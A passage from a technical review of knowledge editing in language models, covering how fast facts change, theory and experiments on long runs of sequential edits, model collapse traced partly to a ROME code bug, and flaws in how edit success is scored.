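The researchers took four models and trained them further on their 46 million triples. They turned each triple into a short form with the subject and relation filled in and the object left blank. In each pass, the model trained on 30% of the triples, and those it had most trouble with were more likely to be chosen. They then tested it on 10,000 of the triples it had trained on, giving partial credit for answers that shared words with the right one. The best score was 81.64%, from a version of LLaMA-2 with 13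 billion weights. T5-large, a much smaller model, scored 63.07%.

LLaMA-2 had about 280 weights for every triple and still scored well below 100%. In a trial on only 426,000 triples, the smallest of the four models recalled more than 95% word for word. So a model can learn tens of millions of facts through ordinary training, but it makes more mistakes than with a small set. The experiment did not involve model editing, so it does not show whether a series of separate edits would do better or worse.

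### How fast facts change

A model's initial errors need correcting only once, but the world keeps changing. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) provides data for estimating how fast. Its test set, WikiBigEdit, consists of edits by Wikidata contributors.

The method compares two copies of Wikidata from different dates. A program separates unchanged triples from those that are new or altered in the later copy. It discards triples with names that are in non-Roman scripts or longer than five words. It also discards triples whose subject and relation have more than one object, because a question about them would have several right answers. GPT-3.5 turns the remaining triples into questions, and a final check removes any question that reveals its answer. Eight comparisons covering 1 February to 1 July 2024 produced 506,035 question-answer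 pairs, or about 101,000 a month and 3,350 a day.

Thede and colleagues tested the questions on five models with seven or eight billion weights each, and report 82% as unsolved. These models were small even for 2024, and a large current model would presumably answer more of the questions correctly.

"Changed" is misleading here because it includes facts newly added to Wikidata. The questions include which continent the Russian city of Krasnodar is part of and who supervised Omar Khayyám, a Persian scholar who died in the twelfth century. Neither answer changed in 2024. Thede and colleagues could date only 10,409 of the pairs, about 2%, and although recent events dominated those, many were older. They do not say what share of the whole set reflects real events. Wikidata also gained more than 13,000 items a day between late 2023 and 2026, so much of the difference between two copies comes from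 additions to the database.

The number of real changes may be smaller than 101,000 a month, because the additions inflate that figure. It may also be larger, because the filters remove a lot, including most names written in Chinese or Arabic script, and Wikidata never records many of the things on Pinter and Elhadad's list, such as where a head of state is today. Work by Giordano and Razniewski suggests that most facts, once correct, stay correct. They sorted 100 random Wikipedia subjects by how likely knowledge about them was to change. They expected no change ever for 46, such as dead people and chemical compounds, and judged change unlikely for another 29 and likely for the remaining 25.

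Model editing can keep up with 3,350 facts a day if speed is the only concern. MEMIT took 2.7 seconds per fact in 2022, so a day's edits would take two and a half hours at that rate. At RLEdit's 0.17 seconds per fact, they would take less than ten minutes. The claim that facts change faster than anyone can edit them is therefore wrong for these facts, although it may be right for a much wider definition of a fact.

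Speed alone is not enough to find out what has changed. Hu and colleagues remark that updating only the affected entries of a knowledge base would require an oracle to locate the changes, and that no existing knowledge base has achieved this. WikiBigEdit avoids this problem by relying on Wikidata's volunteers, who have already identified the changes.

### Two million edits against these numbers

Researchers have reported runs of up to two million edits on one model. The table compares that number with the estimates above, leaving aside for now how well the edits worked.

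| What there is to edit | Size | What two million edits would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in Wikidata | 1.65 billion | 0.1% |
| Triples extracted from GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 2% |
| False triples among those | 14 to 19.5 million | 10 to 14% |
| New or altered facts in WikiBigEdit | 101,000 a month | about 20 months |

The upper rows of the table make the objection look strong, but the last row makes it look weak. Thede and colleagues chose five months because it is close to the usual gap between releases of large models. A developer who replaced a model every five months would need about 500,000 edits between releases to keep up with WikiBigEdit, which is a quarter of the number in the longest run. The developer would need even fewer edits if they skipped the facts that the model already got right.

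Correcting 14 to 19.5 million old errors would take seven to ten times as many edits as the longest run, and each edit needs a correct answer to put in. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate by Heiko Paulheim that a triple costs $2 to $6 to produce by hand and $0.01 to $0.15 to produce automatically. At those rates, 19.5 million corrections would cost $39 million to $117 million by hand, or about $200,000 to $3 million automatically. A large developer could easily afford the automatic method, but if the program made mistakes, some would end up in the model.

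Some of the false statements are guesses that are better handled in other ways, so the number of edits needed may be much lower. But the extraction missed some of the model's beliefs, and some of those must be wrong too. Nobody has measured either effect, so the third row of the table is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

### Would it be enough to edit the popular facts?

Editors could use their two million edits on the facts that people ask about most. Whether this would work depends on where a model's errors are, and according to several findings, they mostly involve things that training text rarely mentions.

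Thede and colleagues estimated how often the subjects and objects of their questions appear in a large body of text like that used for training. The five models did worse on questions whose subjects and objects were rarer. He, Wang and Wang had more control because they chose the training data themselves. Every model they trained was worse at recalling triples with rare entities or relations than triples with common ones. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights was little better at recalling the rare ones than LLaMA-2 with seven billion. In the first GPTKB, too, the share of entities that web searches could confirm fell as the questioning moved further from Bush, and levelled off at about 70%.

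Popularity does not always predict accuracy. Thede and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found no consistent link with accuracy. Giordano and Razniewski measured it by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata. As subjects became more popular, the share of DeepSeek V3.2's statements that the reference texts supported rose from 37% to 48%, but GPT-5.4's share fell from 69% to 62%, probably because GPT-5.4 makes fewer and more cautious statements about obscure subjects. Llama 4 Scout's share was about equally low at all levels of popularity. How often a fact occurs in training text seems to predict errors better than how many people look it up.

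Most of the facts a model has wrong may be rare ones, but these need not cause most of its wrong answers, because people ask about rare facts less often. In an invented example, a model holds 100 million facts, and 80% of questions are about the most popular 5% of them. The model is wrong about 5% of these popular facts and 20% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 questions, 800 would concern popular facts and produce 40 wrong answers, and the other 200 would also produce 40. Correcting the popular facts would halve the number of wrong answers with 250,000 edits, while removing the other half would take 19 million edits.

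None of these studies has data on what people ask, so we don't know how worthwhile this editing would be in practice. The example does show that an editor can prevent many wrong answers with far fewer edits than it would take to correct every wrong fact. It also shows where more editing stops being worth the effort, since each edit to a popular fact prevents 76 times as many wrong answers as an edit to a rare one.

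Choosing which facts to edit by popularity makes the most sense for recent changes. An older model's training data won't include a new head of government, for example, and all five models that Thede and colleagues tested did worse on facts from after the start of 2023. Such facts are few, news reports make them easy to find, and many people ask about them. The selection would still have the bias that Pinter and Elhadad warned of, and it would do little for people with specialized questions. Larger models may not help these people either, because Hu and colleagues expect that larger size alone will only shift fabrication to more obscure subjects.

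## What theory says about adding edit upon edit

A developer who makes 500,000 edits between releases needs the early ones to still work after the later ones. Researchers can study this mathematically for locate-then-edit methods, because every edit changes a matrix that the model also uses to recall other facts.

### Why edits interfere

In the earlier toy case with two-number vectors, W returns every key unchanged. An editor wants the key (1, 0) to give (0, 1). The single-edit formula does this by turning W into the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the edit also changes the output for another fact, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). The overlap of the two keys, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is 0.6, so the other fact receives 0.6 times the change meant for the first.

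Suppose the editor then makes another edit to restore the second fact. That works, but the key (1, 0) now gives (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so the repair has undone 36% of the first edit. Repeating the two edits in turn would gradually get both facts right, but sequential editors don't normally return to old edits.

*AnyEdit++* (2026), which deals with edits to long passages, proves a general version of this for edits that an editor fits jointly. The error that other edits cause in one target is at most the sum of the interactions between that target's key and the key of each other edit. If all the keys were at right angles, the edits would not interfere with each other.

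The worst overlap is between two facts about the same subject. ROME and MEMIT compute the key from texts that end in the subject's name, so Michael Jordan's sport and his birthplace have practically the same key. If one edit requires that key to produce (0, 1) and another requires (1, 0), no matrix can do both, and the best compromise is halfway between them. This is a problem for real updates, because a new head of government changes several facts about the same country or person at once.

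### Solving for all the edits together

In the two-number example, one matrix does satisfy both demands. It has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), and an editor can find it by considering both keys at once. Batch editing does this for many keys. The change it makes to the original weights is

Δ = λ₁ R Kᵀ (λ₁ K Kᵀ + λ₂ K₀ K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of all the edits, and the columns of R are their residuals, each measured from the original weights. R Kᵀ adds up the changes needed for the edits, ignoring overlap between keys, and the inverse corrects for that overlap. Inside the inverse, K Kᵀ records how the edited keys overlap with each other, and K₀ K₀ᵀ does the same for a large sample of keys from the model's existing knowledge. These old keys act as a penalty that limits changes to what the matrix does in a direction more strongly the more heavily they use it. The numbers λ₁ and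 λ₂ set how much the new facts and the old ones count, and MEMIT's defaults are 1 and 15,000.

In the example, suppose the edited key is (1, 0), the only old key is (0.6, 0.8), and both λ's equal 1. The formula then multiplies the residual (−1, 1) by the row (1, −0.75). This row is at right angles to the old key, so the old fact's output is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the formula covers most sequential locate-then-edit methods. Letting λ₁ grow without limit forces the new facts to fit exactly, as in ROME, and letting λ₂ do so keeps the old outputs fixed, as in AlphaEdit. Computing the change is also routine. It avoids the NP-hardness that Pinter and Elhadad cite because it finds the best compromise among the requirements and does not have to satisfy them all.

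As edits accumulate, a layer soon can't fit them all exactly. In the two-number layer, two keys already determine the whole matrix, so a third key, (0, 1), now gives (0.75, 0.25) instead of itself. In general, the number of independent keys a matrix can map to exactly the chosen outputs is limited to the number of entries in each key, which is 14,336 for an edited layer in the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. The number of successful edits can exceed this limit, because an edit succeeds whenever the right word ranks first, even if the output vector is somewhat off. But beyond the limit, the edits generally can't all fit exactly, whatever order they are made in.

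### How much real keys overlap

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) studies how far language models store facts on top of one another. It derives mathematically that the amount of overlap determines how much edits interfere with original knowledge and with earlier edits. It finds overlap in every model it examines. The overlaps average about zero but have heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely overlap while a few overlap strongly. The paper also finds a regular relation between overlap and model size, and therefore suggests editing larger models with sparser designs.

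Real keys are also concentrated in a small part of the available space. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 100,000 Wikipedia sentences through Llama 3 and GPT-J and collected about 40 million keys from one layer of each. They split the keys into independent directions and measured the keys' strength along each one. The top 1% of directions accounted for over 23% of the total strength.

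This makes some facts harder to edit than others. The paper gives each edited key k a score, which it calls editability:

E = kᵀ C⁻¹ k / μ

Here C is the table of how the old keys vary together, and μ is the strength of the penalty that protects them. A single edit closes E / (1 + E) of the residual, where E is the key's score. A key with a score of 9 gets 90% of its intended change, while a key in a crowded direction might score 0.5 and get only a third. Relaxing the penalty would close more of the residual but disturb more old facts. Pinter and Elhadad noted that popular facts seem harder to edit, and crowding might also help explain this if the keys for those facts lie in more crowded directions.

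Overlap between facts makes damage possible, but how bad it gets depends on how the editor combines its edits. *Knowledge in Superposition* therefore goes too far when it calls overlap the fundamental reason why long runs of edits fail. In the WISE experiments, MEMIT did far better when it made its edits in a batch than in sequence, even though the same facts overlap to the same degree either way.

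### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues compare three ways of combining them. Some editors, including MEMIT when someone runs it repeatedly, ignore earlier edits, so only K₀ and the current key go into the inverse. Others also put the keys of all earlier edits there, which penalizes disturbing them. AlphaEdit does this in its usual sequential form. The third way is a new rule that reproduces batch editing one step at a time. With λ₁ set to 1, it is

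Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ Aₜ⁻¹

where Aₜ is the matrix in the batch formula's inverse, with the keys of every edit up to and including the current one. The bracket is the gap between the wanted value and what the matrix gives now, so it takes account of everything that earlier edits have already done to this key. After each step, the weights are exactly those that a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced.

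The analysis then bounds the overall size of the edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An example from the paper, in which every key is a single number, shows why the bounds differ. The example has one old key, equal to 1, and every edit has a key and a residual of 1.

| How the editor treats earlier edits | Upper bound on growth after t edits | Growth in the example after 10,000 edits |
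|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Proportional to t | 5,000 |
| Penalizes disturbing them | Proportional to 1 + log t | About 8.8 |
| Reproduces batch editing | Constant | Just under 1 |

All 10,000 edits have the same target, a change of 1, so the correct total is about 1. The other two rules keep adding to a change they have already made. The example exaggerates this problem, though, because it fixes the residual at 1 for every edit. If an editor remeasured the residual each time, it would be almost zero after a few edits. The bounds describe worst cases, and a method with a poor bound may still behave well in practice.

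*BetaEdit* (2026) compares only the first two approaches and proves that taking account of earlier edits changes the weights less in total than ignoring them. According to the paper, this advantage grows with the number of edits because new edits become more likely to overlap with old ones.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

The bounds assume that keys and residuals never exceed some fixed length and that keys are spread over all directions, but neither assumption can be relied on.

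The constant in the third bound is larger when the keys make less use of their least-used direction. Real keys are concentrated in a few directions, so the bound could be enormous even though it stays constant over time. The proofs of the logarithmic and constant bounds also require the edited keys to cover every direction, which takes at least 14,336 edits in Llama 3, while the paper's experiments stop at 10,000.

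The limit on residuals is the more serious problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that each basic single-fact edit changes the squared size of the matrix by

(‖new value‖² − ‖old value‖²) / ‖key‖²

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. In the two-number example the new and old values both have length 1, so the matrix stays the same size. In real models, the researchers found that the search for a new value tends to produce longer vectors when the matrix is already large. A larger matrix then leads to longer values, which make the matrix larger still. If this continues, growth is exponential, and the measured growth for MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J was roughly that.

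This is consistent with the linear bound, which holds only while residuals stay limited. According to the earlier paper, residuals can grow along with the weights, and this growth can be explosive shortly before a model collapses. Its bounds therefore apply to an editor that is still working properly, but don't guarantee that it will keep working.

As a remedy, Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose rescaling each new value to the typical length found in the unedited model. Under the patterns they measured, this keeps the matrix from growing without limit. Adding this step raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%.

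### Testing the batch-equivalent rule

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. The three approaches ranked in the order the bounds suggest. Editors that ignored earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits, while those that penalized disturbing earlier edits lasted for thousands before many declined. The batch-equivalent versions held up best. The table shows results for one of them, based on MEMIT, on the eight-billion-weight Qwen3.

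| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: efficacy / generalization / specificity | 98.8 / 54.4 / 11.3 | 91.3 / 49.0 / 8.8 |
| ZsRE: efficacy / generalization / specificity | 94.8 / 89.1 / 38.2 | 90.9 / 84.5 / 37.2 |
| MMLU exam score after CounterFact edits | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Size of the first edited layer, CounterFact | 170 | 212 |

The specificity scores count only the model's top choice, which makes the low figures less alarming. On CounterFact with Llama 3, even GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, scored only 21.6%, and a batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8%. The slow decline in efficacy is a real problem. It comes from batch editing itself, so reproducing a batch more faithfully cannot fix it. The first edited layer was also still growing at the end of the run, though more slowly than at the start.

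The comparisons with rival methods are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that RLEdit scored zero on every measure after 6,000 single edits to Llama 3. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who also edited one fact at a time, report 81.6% efficacy for RLEdit on ZsRE with a Llama 3 model of the same size. The wide gap suggests that the results depend heavily on settings or implementation.

Exact equivalence also depends on exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and a method that builds each result on the last accumulates the rounding errors. The quickest version of the new rule reached 81.2% efficacy on CounterFact after 10,000 edits, compared with 91.3% for a true batch. A version that kept running totals and recomputed the change from the original weights each time matched the batch to one decimal place.

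Those totals are two matrices, one for the overlaps among keys and one for the requested changes. They stay the same size as edits accumulate, and in Llama 3 the matrix of overlaps takes about 0.8 gigabytes per edited layer. For this kind of editing, they are the perfect memory that Knoblauch and colleagues said an optimal learner needs, so an editor doesn't have to keep a list of past edits. It could also wait until somebody needs an updated model and solve for all the new edits then.

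The guarantee covers a single layer, or several layers solved as separate problems. MEMIT's usual procedure doesn't qualify, because changing one layer alters the keys in the next. With that procedure, the researchers' rule reached 89.7% efficacy on CounterFact when they took the target values from the original model and 93.8% when they took them from the edited one, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary batch. Losing the guarantee therefore did little harm over 10,000 edits, but no theorem covers longer runs of this kind.

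### Lifelong normalization

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Edits, More Stable* that UltraEdit, RLEdit and similar editors share a step the paper calls lifelong normalization. For each edit, the editor takes the key and the gradient at the layer's output, which gives the direction in which that output should move. It keeps a running average and spread for every entry in these vectors over all edits so far, and normalizes each new vector by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. It then uses ridge regression, which penalizes large changes, to find the change in weights that best fits the normalized vectors.

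Subtracting the average gradient removes the part that all the edits share. Suppose the average so far is (10, 0) and two new edits have gradients (11, 0) and (10, 1). These point in almost the same direction, so the resulting changes would add up. After subtraction, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Dividing by the spread keeps unusually large gradients from dominating.

Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected size of each update stays within a fixed limit and updates for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal (at right angles) on average. An orthogonal update can still add something unwanted to an earlier fact's output, but unlike the repair in the two-number example, it doesn't reverse the earlier edit.

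Limiting the size of each update does not limit the size of their total. If all the updates are the same size and at right angles to each other, the total grows with the square root of their number, by Pythagoras' theorem. This is much slower than growth in proportion to the number of updates, but two million edits in groups of 100 make 20,000 updates, which together would be about 141 times the size of one.

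The theory also explains the odd result that, in the team's tests, the second half of a sequence of edits worked better after the first half than by itself. According to the analysis, the early edits supply data for the running averages, so later edits start with accurate averages. The facts in the early edits don't seem to matter much. StableEdit, an editor built by Ma and colleagues, begins with some warm-up edits, and replacing these with edits from an unrelated medical set changed its scores by only 0.43 points on average.

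The benefit of more edits shrinks once the averages are accurate, so the title's "more edits, more stable" should not be taken as a general law. StableEdit's efficacy on WikiBigEdit with Llama 3 fell from 81% after about 17,000 edits to 72% after 500,000.

### What nobody can check directly

The proof assumes that edits are random draws from one unchanging source, but news doesn't fit that description. It also assumes that changes in the true average and spread of the gradients, taken over all possible edits, shrink faster than one divided by the number of editing steps. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this second assumption directly, because the true values are hidden. They track the running estimates instead and find that these soon stabilize.

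This is weak evidence because a running average over a million items hardly moves when another hundred arrive, even if the true average is shifting. The argument also has a gap. Ma and colleagues describe a loop in which controlled updates and steady gradients maintain each other. The proof works only if the drift fades, but their theorem shows just that updates stay within a limit, and limited updates could still cause a steady drift.

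The experiments partly support the theory. Across 20,000 edits to GPT-J, consecutive updates from StableEdit and UltraEdit were close to orthogonal with normalization but not without it. In a test on the seven-billion-weight Mistral, removing normalization cut StableEdit's efficacy from 78.9% to 39.1%, which Ma and colleagues call a collapse. However, the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its other scores were almost identical too, so the edits made without normalization had no effect. Normalization helped in this test by making the updates large enough to work, not by preventing damage.

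Normalization alone is also not enough. MALMEN, an older editor that, according to the paper, uses both normalization and ridge regression, scored below 4% on ZsRE after 20,000 edits to Llama 3.

### Damage to the strongest directions

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks in the structure of the matrix for the reason a model loses its ability to use language after too many edits. Bounds on size don't explain this loss. Any matrix is a sum of mappings, each of which takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. The mappings with the largest singular values are the dominant ones.

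The researchers rebuilt matrices in Llama 3 from only the strongest mappings, those whose singular values add up to 5% of the total. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They then added random noise of equal size to different groups of mappings. Noise in the strongest groups did severe damage, while noise in the weakest had little or no effect.

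Next, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Efficacy and general ability held steady at first, declined rapidly after round 10 and were almost gone by round 20. By then, individual dominant directions had turned almost 90 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues describe the link only as an association. The timing is a reason for caution, because their overall measure of damage to the dominant part fell sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already doing badly. The gradual turning of single directions may have begun to hurt the model earlier.

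A better test is to protect those directions and see whether the model still works. The team's method, REVIVE, removes any part of an update that involves a dominant input or output direction. With REVIVE, MEMIT reached 83.45% efficacy on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, whereas MEMIT alone deteriorated rapidly. But removing part of an update also makes it smaller, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that controlling the length of new values helps too. The explanations based on direction and size may describe the same process, since changes that grow large enough will outweigh the original dominant directions.

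Each direction protected from edits also leaves one fewer in which to write new facts. The theory doesn't predict how many edits the remaining directions can hold before the edits interfere too much with each other.

### What the theorems take for granted

These results weaken the idea that long runs of edits must ruin a model. Making edits in sequence can work as well as making them in a batch, at least in one layer, and the weights need not grow without limit if the assumptions hold. But a limit on growth doesn't guarantee that the edits work, since an editor that changed nothing would have the tightest limit.

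The theorems also start from keys and wanted values that somebody has already chosen. If the new fact is false, a stable method will preserve it as well as a true one. If the editor has left out related facts that should also change, the edit still counts as complete under the theorems. The theorems therefore don't address Pinter and Elhadad's worries about choosing facts and keeping them consistent.

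Stability also does not ensure that a model can reason with the edited facts. Liu and colleagues list superficial editing, in which a model gives the new answer without absorbing the fact behind it, as an unsolved problem. On Mistral, StableEdit's efficacy was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the version without normalization, whose edits had no effect. On questions that required reasoning from the edited facts, StableEdit scored only about seven points higher, at 37.2% against 29.9%.

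## Experiments in which edited models broke down

In 2024 and 2025, several groups edited language models many times in succession and found that the models failed, often within a few hundred edits. Their results seemed to confirm that model editing could never keep up with changes in the world. The methods they tested date from 2021 to 2024, and later methods can sustain far more edits, so the edit counts below are out of date. The same studies also found faults in how researchers score edits, and some of those faults persist in 2026.

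### Slow loss, then sudden collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) one fact at a time. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact records, with no repeated subjects. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits the model had lost and how well it did on four GLUE tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

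With ROME, new edits almost always worked at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse. Its GLUE scores often fell too. Gupta and colleagues call this gradual forgetting. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit broke the model. It lost nearly all the earlier edits, its GLUE scores fell to zero, and new edits soon stopped working. Given the start of a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show*, it wrote "CBS" over and over.

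MEMIT, which here also made one edit at a time, lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME and lasted longer. The sudden collapse came after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and about 4,000 on GPT2-XL, although GPT2-XL had lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before that. Models edited with MEND had lost every earlier edit before reaching 100 edits. Fine-tuning never caused a sudden collapse, but the model retained only a handful of its earlier edits at any time.

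### A mistake in ROME's code

The two phases had different causes. Gupta and colleagues took the facts that had triggered ROME's collapses and made each one the first edit to a fresh model, and the model still broke. These "disabling edits" moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. But the fact that had broken the model under MEMIT did no such harm as a first edit, so MEMIT's collapse depended on the edits before it.

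*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse, and this happened in all three models it tested. The paper counts a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, exceeds 1,000. In most of the edits that caused collapse, the subject of the fact was a single common word at the start of the prompt.

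The cause was a programming error. ROME's formula uses a key averaged over several texts with random openings. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the published code used this averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. It divided by the overlap of the two keys instead of the averaged key's overlap with itself. Suppose the averaged key is (1, 0) and the bare key is (0.01, 1). In the simple version of the formula, the code divides by 0.01 when it should divide by 1, so the change is about 100 times too large. For most facts the two keys are similar and the error does little harm, but *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that they differ greatly for the facts whose edits cause collapse.

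With the same key used throughout, GPT-J went through 5,000 sequential ROME edits without collapsing. Efficacy was 97.9%, compared with 62.4% for the original code. The edits still did gradual damage. Specificity was 59.5%, down from 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model. A thoroughly broken model would score about 50% by chance. The collapse, which was the most dramatic evidence against ROME, therefore came from an easily fixed bug, but the gradual damage comes from the method itself.

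### What happened to general abilities

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tried more methods on newer models, mainly the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They made CounterFact edits one at a time and then tested the models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and common sense. The table shows MMLU scores for the base version of Llama 2, which scored 45.9% before editing. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

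| Method | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | not reported |
| MEMIT | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| MEND | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| GRACE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |

After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models replied to everything with empty text or random characters. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers.

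In tests by Li and colleagues, 100 MEMIT edits lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by about 3% but its arithmetic score by nearly a third, which seems at odds with their conclusion that editing harms all abilities to roughly the same extent. In one problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited model correctly gave a total of 366. After 50 MEMIT edits it answered 306, because it left out the first month, and after 50 ROME edits it answered 9. Errors in multi-step reasoning may be an early sign of damage that multiple-choice exams miss.

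The study recommends most editing methods only for a few dozen updates. That fits the results for ROME, but 1,000 edits with either PMET or MEND seem to have done no harm to Llama 2. However, the study did not measure whether the edits worked, and a method that changed nothing would also do no harm. Mistral scored zero after only 20 PMET edits.

Editing was also slow. Li and colleagues estimated that 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 would take about 120 hours on one graphics processor, or 43 seconds per edit. At that rate, one day's new and altered facts from WikiBigEdit would take 40 hours to edit in, so editing would fall behind.

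### Larger models, chat models and safety

Li and colleagues' data do not support their further conclusion that editing harms larger models less. They edited six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest scored zero on every exam, but the largest fell from 26% to 3% on MMLU, while the model with one billion weights stayed at about 25%. None of the six scored much above the guessing rate before editing, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose. With MEMIT, 100 edits made little difference at any size. The MEMIT scores for two of the models are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

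Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, had mixed effects on how well models withstood editing. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama 2 had lost about a tenth of its arithmetic score, while the base version had lost nearly a third. With Mistral, the base version did better, scoring 25% on MMLU after the same number of MEMIT edits, while the instruction-tuned version scored zero.

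The researchers measured safety with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common falsehoods, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognizes hateful statements. Safety scores dropped only slightly until the models began to fail in general, although the paper's summary describes safety as "significantly weakened". Twenty ROME edits to the chat version of Llama 2 lowered its TruthfulQA score from 30.2% to 29.1%. After 50 edits the score was 25.0%, but by then the MMLU score had also fallen, from 45% to 27%.

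After 100 edits, when this model could hardly answer anything, its TruthfulQA score was back up to 29.7%. Both safety tests offer a fixed set of options, so even a broken model can pick the right one by chance. Neither test includes dangerous requests that a model should refuse, so we can learn little from the study about whether edits weaken refusals.

### Why single edits looked better than they were

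Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits work in the first place. They used QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, one of which consists of real Google searches. Unlike most tests of editing, theirs involved correcting real errors, because they edited only answers that a model had got wrong. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, which ruled out damage from earlier edits.

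On the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors, whereas the usual tests give success rates of about 96%. FT-M, a form of ordinary fine-tuning, corrected 61.1%, the repaired version of ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%.

Yang and colleagues also applied their scoring method to the older test sets to check whether harder questions explained the low scores. Across three models, average efficacy fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so most of the gap came from the scoring method.

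One cause is teacher forcing, which means that the test feeds the model the correct answer's own tokens while it is answering. QAEdit includes the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and the answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. Suppose that each of his names is one token, and that an edit has failed, so that the model starts its answer with "Albert". In ordinary use, it would predict the next token from its own text, probably write "Einstein", and give a wrong answer. With teacher forcing, the test goes like this:

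1. The model sees the question and predicts "Albert", which is wrong.
2. The test discards "Albert" and shows the model the question followed by "Wilhelm". The model predicts "Conrad", which is right.
3. The test shows it the question followed by "Wilhelm Conrad". The model predicts "Röntgen", which is right.

The edit scores two out of three, or 67%, although anyone who asked the model the question would get the wrong name. The model may have learned to complete Röntgen's name in its original training, in which case those two correct tokens are not due to the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing is convenient because it produces all the answer's tokens in a single pass through the model.

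The usual score is also flawed because it gives credit for each matching token, even if the answer as a whole is wrong. The usual test also cuts off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In another, it gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both answers would get full marks if the test cut them off right after the correct part.

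Finally, the usual test repeats the exact wording used in the edit. Gupta and colleagues had already edited facts in the form of questions and found that about 70% of the successful edits failed to appear when the model had to complete a sentence instead. One model had learned to answer that Martha Neumark was born in 1904, but it completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each flaw on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows their results as percentages, and each row includes the changes made in the rows above it.

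| How the test works | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Adds an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Stops using teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judges the answer as a whole | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Lets the model finish its answer | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0 | 10.8 |

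Letting the model finish its answer lowered the score most for every method except GRACE. GRACE lost most of its score when the words "Please answer the question" came before the question. The extra words probably move the input's vector outside the radius of the stored entry, which is consistent with GRACE's poor generalization in earlier tests.

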